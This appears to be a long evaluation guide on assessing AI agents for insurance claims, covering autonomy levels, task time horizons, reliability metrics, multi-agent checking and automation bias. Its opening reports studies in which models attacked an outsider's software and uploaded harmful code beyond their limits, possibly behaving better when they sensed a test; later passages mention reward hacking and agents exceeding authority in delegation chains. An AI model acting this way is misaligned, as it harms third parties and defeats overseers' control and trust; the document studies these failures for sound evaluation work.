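Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. Mythos 5 was the most extreme case. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

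Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models on 100 new simulated scenarios. In each, the agent had failed several times at a security exercise and could try to attack an outsider's software project instead.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason in its reasoning for not proceeding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
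| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5's output mostly cited obstacles, and it might behave differently without them. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs its output stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. The attacks were still outside the limits it had been given.

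Anthropic's own inquiry, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day in October, counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic considered the main case about as serious as one it had disclosed in September, in which the same model uploaded a harmful package to a public software library during another exercise. The company judged that Mythos 5 had strayed somewhat less from its task this time because the model had tried permitted methods first. Anthropic explains that in the earlier incidents, Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude therefore had some reason to think its targets were simulated, but Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic still found Mythos 5's reasoning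 biased towards that conclusion.

Both inquiries found that newer models behaved much better, but they differ on why. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. The institute cannot rule out that the newer models held back because they recognised that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of its runs in the new scenarios, while Anthropic's later models did so much more often.

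Both explanations could be partly right. Comparing models cannot separate them, because the models differ in both training and awareness of being tested. A better experiment would use one model and vary how much the situation resembles a test. Looking only at runs in which the model's reasoning never mentions a test would not be enough, because a model can respond to signs of a test without writing about them.

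The insurer has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it uses files marked as an audit to test the effect of the savings target, Product B may handle them more carefully than ordinary claims. The insurer should send the test claims through the normal process, in the normal format, and block any resulting payments or letters.

### The case against reading intent into transcripts

In the 1970s, several research groups tried to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water" and then "bird" when she saw a swan. Some people took this as a new compound word, but she may have been naming the water and the bird separately. Herbert Terrace, who ran a similar project with a chimpanzee called Nim, later studied the recordings and concluded that Nim's teachers had prompted many of his signs.

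Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, risks repeating these mistakes. They say researchers rely on striking anecdotes, attribute human traits too readily and lack a strong theory of what they are looking for. They also call for more experiments with proper control conditions. Several of them worked at the institute that later investigated Mythos 5. Their criticism applies well to isolated transcripts, where a sentence that sounds like a confession is weak evidence.

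The Mythos 5 case began as that kind of evidence, with a few alarming runs, mostly by one model. The replays address part of the criticism because they tested a falsifiable prediction, changed the relevant facts in a controlled way and compared rates across models. The prediction failed, since Mythos 5 did not stop when it had evidence that the maintainer was real.

The replays do not rule out a simpler explanation, that a model tends to continue whatever its summary describes as already under way. XenoSpectrum reports that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. The new scenarios start before any attack on an outsider, and Mythos 5 still tried to deliver harmful code in 60% of runs, so continuing an unfinished attack does not fully explain its behavior. It may explain much more about Opus 5, which often continued the attack in the replays but tried to deliver harmful code in only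 1% of runs in the new scenarios.

Other parts of the criticism still apply. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they rely heavily on what the models write about themselves, and that their results may not extend beyond security exercises. They also used a language model, Opus 5, to classify the runs. "Motivated reasoning" is a term from human psychology, but the researchers can describe the pattern without it, as errors that favour continuing and become more frequent during an attack. The insurer should take the same care and record that Product B refused 17 percentage points more of the borderline claims when the savings target was unmet, without saying that Product B wanted to save money. It can attach both versions of the instructions to the record.

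## Measuring how much a system can be left to do alone

The seller of Product B also promises that the product needs no supervision. To test that promise, the insurer first has to decide which kind of supervision it would give up. Supervision can range from a clerk approving every payment to nobody watching the agent, with several arrangements in between.

### Five roles for the person in charge

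*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five levels of autonomy by what the user does while the agent works. The insurance examples below are invented, and the last column lists evidence a buyer could ask for to help answer open questions about each level.

| Level and user's role | What the user does | Product B at this level | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
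| 1. Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for single steps | Finds the clause on physiotherapy when an assessor asks | It answers single requests correctly and leaves judgments to the assessor |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over at any time | Drafts a decision that the assessor edits | Assessors can see its work and take over smoothly |
| 3. Consultant | Gives advice while the agent leads | Works through the claim and asks whether a scan was necessary | It asks at the right moments and uses the answers |
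| 4. Approver | Responds only when the agent is stuck or needs permission | Pays ordinary claims and asks before refusing one | It recognises which actions need approval, and approvers catch bad requests |
| 5. Observer | Reads the logs and can only switch the agent off | Pays and refuses claims by itself | It succeeds without help, its worst errors are tolerable, and monitoring catches trouble in time |

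Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a simple one run unattended on a narrow task, so a high level does not mean that an agent is good. They think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. Exceptions include work in a closed environment and work so complex that a person would make it worse by intervening.

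For an insurer, the largest change comes between levels 3 and 4, where staff stop seeing most of the work. An approver who gets hundreds of requests a day may start to accept them without reading them. The insurer can check for this by adding requests with known errors to the queue and counting how many the approvers reject.

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to find the right level for an agent. The tester sets a target success rate and runs the agent without help. If it misses the target, the tester adds approvals, then advice, and so on until the agent reaches it. As an invented example, suppose the insurer requires 95%, and Product B reaches 90% alone and 96% when an assessor approves or rejects its refusals. Product B would then be at level 4. An outside body could repeat such tests and certify the highest level at which the agent may operate. The certificate would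 lapse if the agent's tools or surroundings changed.

The procedure has two weaknesses. Its success rate counts a misfiled letter and a wrongly refused operation as one failure each, regardless of how much harm each does. Assessors are also likely to be more attentive during a short test than after a year of approving requests.

Buyers should ask which scale a seller is using, because the same term can mean different things on different scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels above, traces such scales back to a ten-level one for remotely controlling undersea equipment. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several modern versions. On one of them, level 2 is "AI as a consultant", which acts only when a person calls on it, whereas on the scale of Feng and colleagues the user is the consultant and the agent leads.

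### How long a task an agent can finish

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how large a task an agent can complete without help. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the task's length is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. Agents then attempt each task six times. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

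To find that length, METR fits a logistic curve, on which the success rate falls smoothly as tasks get longer. Write *t* for the human time a task takes, *h* for the 50% horizon and β for how steeply success falls. The predicted success rate is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate:

*t* = *h* × ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^(1/β)

At 80%, (1 − *p*)/*p* is one quarter, so a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and β = 1 has an 80% horizon of 4 hours. If its success fell more gradually, with β = 0.5, its 80% horizon would be only 1 hour. With β = 1, its 99% horizon would be just under 10 minutes. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% horizons. Estimating a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and any faulty tasks could distort the result.

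The horizons have grown quickly. A review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gives 2 seconds for GPT-2, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly 2 hours for o3, doubling roughly every seven months. METR puts GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes, and its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was about 4 hours 49 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

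A measured time horizon depends strongly on the tasks used. In the discussion under *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, one commenter counted only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range where models had made their progress in 2025. Another comment pointed out that a few odd failures on very short tasks can lower the 80% horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that enlarging the task set slightly changed the quantity it estimates. The tasks changed again in November, so a buyer given a time horizon for a current model should ask which tasks it is based on.

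A 16-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it would take a person. It does not mean that an agent can work unattended for 16 hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. METR would class a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a long task.

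The insurer's work is of that kind. Suppose an assessor takes 20 minutes to assess a claim. If METR's curve applied to insurance, the invented agent with the 16-hour horizon would succeed on about 98% of claims (1 / (1 + 20/960)). It would still get about 200 of the month's 10,000 claims wrong.

### Tests on paid work

METR's tasks have clear success criteria that software can check. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when evaluators judge the whole result instead. Several benchmarks therefore use work that people do for pay.

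On the Remote Labor Index, the benchmark of freelance projects, most early failures were of two kinds. Scale AI examined hundreds of submissions from the first agents tested and found that 45.6% fell below a professional standard, while 35.7% had incomplete or malformed deliverables, such as truncated videos and empty folders. These failures need different supervision, because a simple program can detect an empty folder, but judging an architectural drawing takes someone who knows the trade. The proportions may have changed, as newer agents succeed more often.

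Other benchmarks use office work. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes APEX-Agents, whose tasks come from investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The agent has to work among many irrelevant files, and about 90% of the outputs are written answers. OpenAI designed GDPval to cover the economy more broadly. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise its selection of fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, including chip design and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite weak results in software engineering.

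Their criticism makes sense for someone tracking the most advanced models. But an insurer is interested in routine administration, which such a selection leaves out, and none of the 11 fields is insurance.

Epoch AI tests models on its own work, which is closer to what an employer would do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee, and it got one attempt per task with no human help. Models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and had more trouble with open-ended work. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, produced a graph too cluttered to read easily, even with many examples of Epoch's style.

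OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards". In Hong's November test, however, GPT-6.2 Astra fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. Both statements can be true because they concern different tasks and standards. But a buyer who stops checking the model's work because of the advertisement is taking a risk that Epoch would not take with its own work.

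Epoch has nevertheless partly automated one task, making basic charts. Hong and colleagues removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* recommends choosing tasks that people regularly do, testing how well AI does them, and retesting as models improve. The insurer could do the same with each type of claim. It would need to test each type more than once, because a single success does not show that the product would succeed again.

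### What an average success rate leaves out

Rabanser and colleagues, who found only small reliability gains over 24 months, borrowed their approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers do not certify a system on its average performance. They divide reliability into four dimensions and score each from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Main calculation | Result across the 15 models |
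|---|---|---|
| Consistency: does it get the same result each time? | Average of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs of a task that succeed | Low in all models, with little improvement |
| Robustness: does it cope with changed conditions? | Accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 | Good with faulty tools, more variable with reworded instructions |
| Predictability: does its confidence match its results? | 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)², where *c* is its stated confidence and *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure | Better calibration, but uneven ability to tell successes from failures |
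| Safety: how much harm do its violations do? | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) | Fewer violations in recent models |

The consistency score also measures whether the agent performs similar actions in a similar order, and whether its use of time and money is stable. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an average could hide a rare disaster. A high safety score can still mean many violations. If Product B broke a rule on 2% of claims, with an average severity of 0.5, it would score 0.99 despite 200 violations a month.

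The experiments used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded every instruction in five ways, changed the format of the data and tools, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

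Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to solve a problem. The agents coped well with broken tools, but some did worse when the researchers rephrased the request. If an insurer used such an agent, two patients with the same claim could get different decisions because their doctors write differently. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

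Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably, but a well-calibrated system may still not show which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Suppose Product B reports 90% confidence on every claim and is right on 90% of them. Its calibration is perfect, and its predictability score is 1 − (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9²), or 0.91. But the insurer cannot use that confidence to choose which claims to check, because it is the same for all of them. The insurer needs Product B to report lower confidence on the claims it gets wrong. On GAIA, the ability to report lower confidence on wrong answers did not improve noticeably, and it declined in some of the newest models.

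The study has several limits. It used one harness per benchmark and a language model to judge safety violations. With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, a single task shifts the average success rate by almost 4 points. The researchers used the least random output setting for models that allow it, so products with other settings may be less consistent. The newest models tested included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the results may not hold for current models.

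A seller's reliability figure also needs context. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. By their definition, an agent that recognises it lacks the information for a decision and passes the case to a person has behaved reliably. A test that counts all these referrals as failures would reward Product B for guessing.

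### Two products that are right nine times in ten

The consistency score matters because systems with the same average accuracy can have very different patterns of error. Suppose two versions of Product B each decide 90% of claims correctly on average. In the version with scattered errors, every claim has a 90% chance of being decided correctly on each run. In the version with concentrated errors, the same 90% of claims are decided correctly on every run, and the other 10% are always decided wrongly.

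| | Scattered errors | Concentrated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Consistency | (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 | 1 |
| Claims right in all five runs | 0.9⁵ = 59% | 90% |
| Wrong decisions on 10,000 claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| If staff decide claims on which two runs disagree | 100 wrong, 1,800 for staff | 1,000 wrong, 0 for staff |
| If staff decide the kind of claim that always fails | Not possible | 0 wrong, 1,000 for staff |

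The last two rows assume that staff decide correctly and that errors on separate runs are independent. Concentrated errors are easier to manage than scattered ones if the insurer can recognise beforehand which kind of claim the product gets wrong. Otherwise they are worse, because a second run repeats the mistake. A second run works well against scattered errors, but the insurer has to pay to process every claim twice. A high consistency score is therefore reassuring only once the insurer knows which kinds of claim the product gets wrong.

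Five runs also make a product look more consistent than it is. When errors are scattered, some claims will come out right all five times by luck, and the measured score will average about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

Real agents fall between these extremes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Product B's errors in the test of policy terms were partly concentrated, with 21 of the 30 involving exceptions to exclusions. The insurer ran each claim only once, so it should run the 60 claims about exceptions four more times before deciding whether to send all such claims to staff or look for a narrower group.

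### Whether better models will make this unnecessary

Rabanser and colleagues argue that making models more capable is enough to make them consistent only in the limit of perfect accuracy, where an agent always succeeds. Current models are far from that limit on realistic tasks, and two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

The objection is stronger for consistency than this reply suggests. The average of the squares of a set of numbers is never less than the square of the numbers' average, so an agent with average success *a* has a consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)². The minimum is 0.64 at 90% success, which is what Product B scores when its errors are scattered, and 0.96 at 99%, so agents have less room to be inconsistent as they approach perfect accuracy.

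No such rule protects the insurer from severe errors. At 99% success, Product B would get 100 claims a month wrong, and the success rate doesn't distinguish errors that delay a small payment from errors that deny someone urgent surgery. High accuracy on normally worded claims also doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on unusual ones. These gaps matter less when an assessor reviews each suggestion before it takes effect, which is why Rabanser and colleagues want reliability requirements to rise with autonomy.

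They also acknowledge that consistency is not always desirable. Someone who asks for ideas for an advertising campaign does not want the same five every time.

### When software can check each step

An unreliable agent can do reliable work if something else catches its mistakes. This helps explain how agents could rewrite very large programs so quickly in 2026. A mature program often comes with many automatic tests, each of which runs part of the program and compares the result with the correct one. The agent can run these tests after every change and try again when one fails, so an engineer doesn't have to approve each step.

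Repeated attempts are very effective when tests can detect failures. If each attempt at a change has a 0.9 probability of success, attempts are independent and the tests catch every failure, only one change in a thousand will remain unsolved after three attempts. Without the tests, the agent could not tell which attempts to discard.

The result depends on the tests, which may miss faults that no one anticipated. Agents can also pass a test without doing the work, which is known as reward hacking. METR uses language models and keywords to search its runs for reward hacking, then has several people check the suspicious ones before it publishes a time horizon.

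The insurer can build a similar collection from settled claims and test Product B on it whenever the seller changes the product. But engineers can test a rewritten program for weeks before anyone uses it, while a refusal letter reaches a patient the next day. The insurer also cannot rely on repeated attempts to remove errors from decisions that no program can check, such as those about medical necessity.

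### Why a team of agents can be less safe than one

A seller might offer a second agent to check the first agent's decisions. If both are built on the same model, the checker may find a wrong refusal convincing for the same reason the first agent did. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which such agents often failed together. Two agents that are each wrong on 10% of claims would both be wrong on only 1% if their mistakes were independent, but the figure is higher for agents that tend to fail together.

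The insurer can measure this by giving the checker a mixture of correct decisions and the 30 wrong ones from the test of policy terms. If the checker accepts 18 of the 30 (an invented result), 60% of the errors get through. An error rate of 10% would then fall to 6%, well above the 1% in the seller's calculation. The insurer should also count how many correct decisions the checker rejects, since a checker that rejected everything would catch every error.

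Pan and colleagues report that in some teams where one agent delegated work to others, agents exceeded their authority more often as the chain of delegation grew longer, even when the team completed more of its tasks. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would have shown an improvement.

One possible reason is that information gets lost in handovers. Suppose the lead agent is told to settle a claim but ask a person before refusing anything over $5,000. If it passes on only "settle this claim", the next agent has no reason to ask. Pan and colleagues list such compressed handovers among the causes of failure in teams, along with misaligned incentives and agents' tendency to conform to one another. They also cite a theoretical result that, without new information from outside, a chain of agents cannot outperform an ideal single decision-maker with the same information. Real agents are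 not ideal decision-makers, so a second look at the same file may still help, but a checker that consults the hospital's own records has a better chance of finding an error.

Pan and colleagues recommend using independent verification, preserving disagreements between agents, and adding "circuit breakers" that stop a failure from spreading. They also recommend keeping permissions in separate software that the agents cannot override. The insurer could put the $5,000 rule in the payment system, which would then block any large refusal that a person had not approved, however many agents had handled the claim. When the insurer tests a team of agents, it should count blocked attempts separately from wrong decisions, because a team that settles more claims correctly may also try more often to exceed its authority.

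## Deciding whether a system's output may settle a case

A rule in the payment system can stop an agent from refusing a large claim on its own, but the insurer first has to decide which decisions need human review. That depends on how often the system is right, how serious each kind of mistake would be, and whether a reviewer would notice one.

### From a score to a decision

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) found no case, among those it analysed, where someone could choose the best action without working out what the action would cause. A student with a high predicted risk of dropping out may be failing a course or may be about to move to another city, and extra teaching would help only if the student is failing. A court that sets a higher bail because a model predicts reoffending may make reoffending more likely. The paper disputes some researchers'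 argument that, for many policy problems, a good predictive model is most of what a decision-maker needs, as a forecast is for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The umbrella has no effect on the rain, and it is obvious what to do if rain is likely.

Product A's score likewise estimates how likely investigators are to mark a claim as improper, but not whether the insurer should refuse it. Some improper claims contain a wrong billing code that a phone call to the clinic would correct. The insurer also needs a goal to decide which claims to review. It should look first at large claims, even those with modest scores, if it wants to recover as much money as possible, but look for patterns across many small claims if it wants to catch dishonest clinics.

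Of the 650 claims that Product A flags in a month, 490 are sound, so refusing every flagged claim would be wrong about three times in four. The flags are still useful for choosing which claims to review, because a flagged claim is about 12 times as likely to be improper as the average claim.

### How sure the insurer must be before it refuses

Suppose for now that the insurer can only pay or refuse. Write *p* for the probability that a claim is improper, *C*₁ for the cost of refusing a sound claim and *C*₂ for the cost of paying an improper one. A refusal is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*₁. A payment is wrong with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *pC*₂. Refusing is the cheaper choice when

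(1 − *p*)*C*₁ < *pC*₂

*C*₁ < *p*(*C*₁ + *C*₂)

*p* > *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂)

In an invented example, a wrong refusal costs $900, because it delays treatment and leads to an appeal, and a wrong payment costs $300. The threshold for refusing a claim is then a 900 / 1,200, or 0.75, probability that it should be refused. The flagged claims average about 0.25. Refusing all 650 would cost 490 × $900, or $441,000, while paying them all would cost 160 × $300, or $48,000. Under this rule, the insurer could still refuse any individual claim with a probability above 0.75.

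The result depends heavily on whose costs the insurer counts. Patients bear most of the cost of a wrong refusal, and many never appeal. If the insurer counted only its own $90 expense for handling complaints, the threshold would fall to 90 / 390, or 0.23. Refusing every flagged claim would then cost $44,100, slightly less than paying them all, even though Product A's accuracy had not changed. An auditor should therefore ask which costs the insurer used to set the threshold and who bears them.

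The rule also requires a real probability, and a score of 0.83 may not be one. Because improper claims are rare, developers often train on a sample in which half the cases are improper. In that sample, a score of 0.83 corresponds to odds of 0.83 to 0.17, or about 4.9 to 1. Among the insurer's own claims, the odds before seeing the score are 2 to 98 instead of 1 to 1. The corrected odds are therefore 4.9 × 2/98, or about 0.10 to 1, which is a probability of about 9%. The insurer can check the score by auditing claims with similar scores and counting how many are improper.

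The insurer can also have someone review the claim. Suppose a careful review costs $30 (also invented) and always finds the right answer. Review is then better than paying unread when *p* × 300 exceeds 30, which means *p* above 0.10, and better than refusing unread when (1 − *p*) × 900 exceeds 30, which means *p* below about 0.97. With such a reviewer available, refusing a claim unread because of Product A's output makes sense only when *p* is above about 0.97. Review is worthwhile over a narrower range if reviewers make mistakes, so the insurer needs to know how accurate they are.

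### When the records mislead

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one model learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that sent these patients home because of their low scores would have taken away the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

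Testing the model on held-back patients would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same intensive care. The project's most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.) The researchers still chose logistic regression because, although it had learned the same pattern about asthma, they could see the weight and change it. They could have corrected the neural network for asthma too, but they could not know what else needed correcting. It might, for example, have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

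Caruana and colleagues later trained a more flexible but still readable model on records of 14,199 patients from the project. It scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843, so on these records they got a model that people could inspect without losing accuracy. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspect that earlier or more aggressive care also explains this.

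A model can also go wrong because of its proxy label, the recorded quantity that developers train it to predict in place of the thing they care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial product that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The programme was for patients with the greatest health needs, but the product predicted health care costs. Sicker patients cost more on average, but Black patients had generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because of barriers to getting care.

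The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, but it was a bad measure of their need for care. At the score where the health system automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection that removed this difference, and the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they and the manufacturer replaced the cost label with one that combined cost and health, the excess illness among Black patients compared with White patients at the same score fell by 84%. The gap came from using cost as the label, a choice that seemed reasonable at the time.

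Product A is trained on labels that come from investigators' marks, so it learns partly what investigators tend to look for. If the insurer then investigates only the claims that Product A flags, next year's training data will contain even fewer improper claims of the kinds it misses. To prevent this, the insurer can also investigate a small random sample of claims, whatever their scores, and add the results to the training data.

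### The case against letting predictions decide

Wang and colleagues argue that problems like these extend beyond the faults of particular products. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. From 387 reports, articles and web pages, they found 47 possible examples and studied eight in detail, including products for hiring, lending and criminal justice. They raise seven objections to predictive optimization and found some evidence for each in all eight cases.

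| Objection | Example from Wang and colleagues | Question about Product A |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Higher bail can make reoffending more likely | Would a phone call work better than a refusal? |
| The label differs from the real concern | Arrests stand in for crimes | What did investigators overlook? |
| Training data differ from the cases at hand | Some courts use a tool trained where violent reoffending was over ten times as common | What share of our own claims are improper? |
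| Some outcomes are hard to predict | A hospital tool for detecting sepsis had a claimed AUC of at least 0.76 but scored 0.63 in an outside study | How accurate is it on our claims? |
| Errors differ between groups | Black and White defendants had different false-positive rates | Who receives the wrong flags? |
| People cannot contest the result | Dutch authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud | Can a patient see and correct the data? |
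| People adapt to the system | Job applicants fill their CVs with keywords | Can a clinic learn which codes avoid flags? |

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers and deployers should have to justify them. At present, critics usually have to prove harm after a system is in use. The abstract of the 2024 version makes only the more modest claim that the concerns cause these systems to fail on their own terms, by not delivering the promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency.

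The argument is weaker against some systems than others. Wang and colleagues chose cases with serious consequences, and much of their evidence is partial or comes from similar products. They accept that a travel agency needs little justification to predict who will want a holiday and send them an advertisement. They ask for more justification when the stakes are high, when people have no alternative, or when the system imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. Refusing to pay for medical care meets at least the first of these conditions.

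Product A also falls partly outside their definition. It assesses whether a claim is improper now, rather than predicting a future event, and it learns to do this from investigators' past judgments. Wang and colleagues call this "automating judgment" and say that it inherits every weakness of human judgment except inconsistency. The objection about unpredictable futures therefore matters less for Product A, but the objection about labels still applies in full.

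A deployer who rejects a predictive model still has to decide the cases somehow, and people may do it worse. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgment as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas. The formulas usually did at least as well, as they did in many later studies. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported a trial with 50 physicians in which a language model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians using conventional resources. Giving physicians access to the model did not significantly improve their scores. Requiring a person to make every final decision can therefore make decisions worse.

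These results are a better reason to run a comparison than to choose any particular product. The insurer should test the whole process it would use against its current one, and against a simple formula, on the same claims. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a formula with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending that had access to 137 inputs. If a short formula does almost as well as Product A, the insurer can publish the formula, and a patient can check whether the insurer applied it correctly.

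### Language models as judges

A language model can apply a written policy directly, so it doesn't have to learn from flawed records of past outcomes. But recent experiments found that its judgment can depend on how someone presents the case, even when the facts are the same.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined 4,551 judgments by language models that checked compliance work, varying how elaborate an account of the procedure accompanied the work. The evidence needed to find an error was always visible. When the account was more elaborate, some models confidently rejected correct work more often. They had become stricter with both good and bad work, but no better or worse at telling them apart. An overall accuracy figure can hide this change. An insurer that uses a second agent to check Product B should therefore count wrongly rejected decisions separately, and test whether the count rises when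 Product B writes longer justifications.

The person describing the case can also affect the outcome. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* gave six models 1,273 cases from medical exam questions. Each model's accuracy changed by at most 6 points when it had to gather the facts by talking with a simulated patient. When the simulated patient reasoned in a biased way, accuracy fell markedly in all six.

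*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a pilot study, found that how far agents deferred to false findings depended on who had supposedly supplied them. An earlier experiment with human readers found that wrong advice did equal harm whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a person. The two experiments are not closely matched, so they are weak evidence of a difference between agents and people, but they do suggest a test for Product B. The insurer can put the same mistaken statement in several copies of a claim, attribute it to a specialist in one, a clerk in another and another insurer's software in a third, and see whether the decision changes.

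None of these experiments used insurance claims, and a current model may do better than those tested. Until the insurer has run such tests on its own files, it has little basis for letting a language model refuse claims that no person has read.

### What reviewers catch

The usual safeguard is to have a person review the output. This review can fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

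Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the visible checks did not detect. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them how sure they were would have revealed little.

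Beginners caught 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it, but they may have spent part of the extra time on repairs. They caught 10 of 36 defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, though practice could also explain the improvement.

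An obvious failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer who has just seen a run of correct flags will be less alert to the next wrong one.

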